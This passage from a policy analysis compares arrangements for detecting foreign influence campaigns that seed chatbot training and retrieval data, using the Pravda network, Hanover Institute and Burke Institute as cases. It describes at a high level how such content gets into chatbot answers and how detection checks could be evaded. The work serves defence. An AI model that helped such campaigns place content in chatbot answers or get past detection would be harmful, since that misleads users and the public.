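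SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A lab would not have to report a chatbot that repeated a false story to a million voters. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar focus. State laws are also politically vulnerable, because a December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state rules on AI.

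Legal duties are strong on independence and durability, since a company cannot drop them after a bad quarter. But they depend on someone outside the company asking a good question. A risk assessment that mentions "coordinated manipulation" in general terms could satisfy an auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, even if no one had searched the logs for a single domain.

### An independent audit network

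Most parts of an independent network already exist, but nobody has connected them. CheckFirst maintains a dashboard of Pravda articles with help from DFRLab, which used it in its search of Common Crawl. Sadeghi reports that by mid-2025 NewsGuard had been testing the leading chatbots every month for about a year. The Estonian institute publishes a leaderboard, and AlgorithmWatch has its access under EU law.

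Regular testing catches changes that a single audit misses. In NewsGuard's May 2025 round, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains but still repeated Russian claims from other unreliable sites. Someone who tested only once and counted only Pravda links would have reported that the companies had solved the problem.

The staff would be the main cost. If the network tests 50 new false claims a month, with a neutral and a leading question for each, on eight chatbots in 20 languages, it would have 16,000 answers to check. At three minutes each, that would take 800 hours, or five people working full time. Covering all 20 languages would take about 20 part-time reviewers instead, plus the local reporters who find the false claims. Adding invented control claims would double the reading. Even so, the network would probably need fewer people than VIGINUM employs.

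Influence campaigns are also cheap to run. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese online shops openly sell tools for getting content into chatbot answers, at roughly $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider claimed more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. The guarantee is probably sales talk, but at these prices a detection network funded by one-off grants would always be behind.

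Nobody has found a secure way to pay for lasting detection. American funding has shrunk, and foundations change their priorities. NewsGuard pays for its tests partly by selling safeguards to the companies it tests, which gives it reasons both to find problems and to avoid offending customers. A levy collected by a regulator would be better. The EU already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for their supervision, but it caps the fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide profit. A company without profits pays nothing, so OpenAI would probably be exempt for now. A levy based on revenue would also cover unprofitable companies, and the money could go to a fund that neither the companies nor the Commission's political leaders control.

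Legal protection for researchers varies by country. EU law gives them a right to public data. In the United States, a lab can close an auditor's account or claim a breach of its terms of service. Hundreds of researchers signed a 2024 open letter asking labs to promise not to do this. The State Department's visa policy is on hold only while a lawsuit continues. The network could reduce these risks by spreading its members across several countries, so that no single government could stop the tests.

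Its permanent weakness is limited access to lab data. Without help from a lab or a regulator, it cannot learn how many users received a bad answer, and it will never see the chatbot accounts that people use to write propaganda.

### The three cases under each arrangement

Three campaigns from earlier sections left very different traces. The Pravda network copies huge amounts of content from sanctioned Russian outlets, the Hanover Institute published reports for Israel under an invented name, and the Burke Institute used borrowed scholarship to hide its Russian operators. The table lists what each arrangement found or could have found. Entries with "could" are guesses about what competent people would have done with the access described above.

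| Arrangement | Pravda network | Hanover Institute | Burke Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab teams | Could have noticed linked sites and copied text in their crawls from 2023 | Could have noticed a brand-new site among their chatbots' sources in August 2026 | OpenAI found it through ChatGPT accounts and reported it in August 2026 |
| Industry body | Could have sent VIGINUM's list of sites to every lab in February 2024 | Probably nothing, since the contractor had declared its client | Could have passed OpenAI's evidence to other labs before publication |
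| Public agency | VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 | Outside VIGINUM's mandate unless it covertly targeted French debate | Could have spotted the copied papers, but would have struggled to prove Russian control |
| Legal duties | Researchers can ask about ChatGPT's citations from January 2027 | The US register listed the contractor in June 2026 and the reports on August 7 | No relevant duty in force at the time |
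| Audit network | Could have seen page counts rising in Common Crawl from November 2024 | Could have read the register and tested chatbots within days | Could have matched the copied papers from late 2025, if somebody had picked out the site |

Open websites exposed Pravda, a public register exposed Hanover, and customer accounts exposed Burke. An organization with only one of these kinds of evidence would have missed at least one campaign or found it late. The audit network could have done something about all three, but its entry for Burke is weak because thousands of small think tanks have websites, and without OpenAI's accounts nobody had much reason to compare Burke's articles with a library.

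Timing also matters less than what labs do after detection. Someone who read the US register daily could have spotted Hanover a week before Politico did, but it would have been more useful for the labs to then count how often their chatbots had cited Hanover's pages and tell the network. Nobody has published that count, and no arrangement now in force in the United States would produce it.

France opened its own register of foreign influence on October 1, 2025. The authority that runs it told the Sénat that it could not afford to hire the experts it needs to check on foreign interference. It might not notice whether a contractor like Piro had registered.

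### Who decides what counts as manipulation

French officials try to avoid ruling on what is true. Roche told deputies that VIGINUM was not meant to be a "ministry of truth". VIGINUM looks for foreign actors who pose as legitimate participants in French debate, regardless of what they say. This approach handles the Pravda network and the Burke Institute well because both hid who they were.

Some people spread false content for money, which makes intent harder to judge. In December 2025 a young man in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video of a coup in France on Facebook and TikTok, where it got more than 17 million views. According to Dhiver, the man was advertising his video-making services. INCYBER's *Cognitive warfare and the brutalization of the information arena* describes VIGINUM's difficulty in separating such profit-seekers from people who mean to damage public debate. A diplomat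 needs to know the difference before accusing a government, but a lab doesn't, because a chatbot that reports the coup as real misleads its user whatever the motive behind the video.

Domestic politics poses the greatest danger to a state detection agency. At a Sénat committee meeting in November 2025, Olivier Cadic noted that VIGINUM had analyzed a Romanian presidential candidate's sudden rise on TikTok and asked who was examining the similar rise of a National Rally candidate in France. Another senator, Stéphane Ravier, called the question scandalous and the French candidate's campaign democratic. An agency that could investigate domestic campaigns would face this dispute at every election. Limiting it to foreign operations allows it to survive, but would also exclude cases like the Kenyan operator who invented citizens to praise a cabinet secretary. A lab has no such limit, since its rules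 apply to any customer.

### Whether openly declared campaigns count

Roche separates covert interference from propaganda that a foreign state publishes openly, and leaves the open kind to the foreign ministry. By that standard, Brad Parscale's websites for Israel, which name their sponsor on every page, would not be VIGINUM's responsibility.

France has a practical reason to draw the line there. Since September 2025 its foreign ministry has run French Response, an openly official account that answers hostile claims, often with irony, for a mostly foreign audience. It has more than 200,000 followers on X. The ministry also wants its embassies to promote France's own narratives. If a lab treated every declared government campaign as manipulation, it would have to exclude France's as well.

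A lab can make its chatbot name the sponsor whenever it uses a page from a declared campaign. This would fix the problem behind the argument for counting such campaigns, which is that a chatbot can pass on the message and drop the label. A detection body would then need one list of deceptive sites, which labs might exclude, and another of declared government sites, which they would label. Hanover would have moved to the second list once it admitted who paid for it, although its invented institute is a good reason to keep it on the first.

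### Whether labs should police content at all

Some people would rather labs left content alone. A few companies already choose the sources behind a large share of the answers people get, and asking them to look for manipulation gives them a respectable reason to remove views they dislike.

The Cipher Brief takes the opposite view and treats the training, retrieval and ranking of AI systems as part of a battlefield. Military language is a poor guide because it suggests that officials should decide which sources a chatbot may use, which is what critics of the closed American offices feared. But leaving content alone is not really an option either, since a search ranking that ignores deception favors whoever publishes most.

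The French plan for a contestable public register offers a middle way. An outside body names a site and gives its reasons, the publisher can object, and each lab decides what to do. This is better than a private list inside a company, but it works only if the register stays short and covers only conduct such as hidden ownership, because people would be right to criticize a register of misleading opinions.

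### Whether publishing methods helps evaders

Investigators disagree about how much to reveal. NewsGuard keeps its prompts secret, while VIGINUM publishes some of its methods and tools, accepting that campaign operators will read them too.

The risk of publishing a detection method depends on how hard the method is to evade. Operators can easily evade a check on domain age by registering domains earlier, but evading a check for copied text means writing new articles or paying someone to write them, which raises the cost of running thousands of pages. Investigators can therefore publish the methods that are hard to evade and withhold the exact thresholds for those that are easy to evade.

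A network could use a simpler compromise for test questions, keeping each month's set private and publishing it with all the answers three months later, when it has moved on to new claims. Companies would have no advance warning, and outsiders could still check the scoring. The network should also report the months in which it found nothing. During the municipal elections, the French officials who met each week to review foreign interference treated a week without a detection as useful information. Similarly, a lab that searched its logs for the Pravda sites and found no citations could report that in one sentence.
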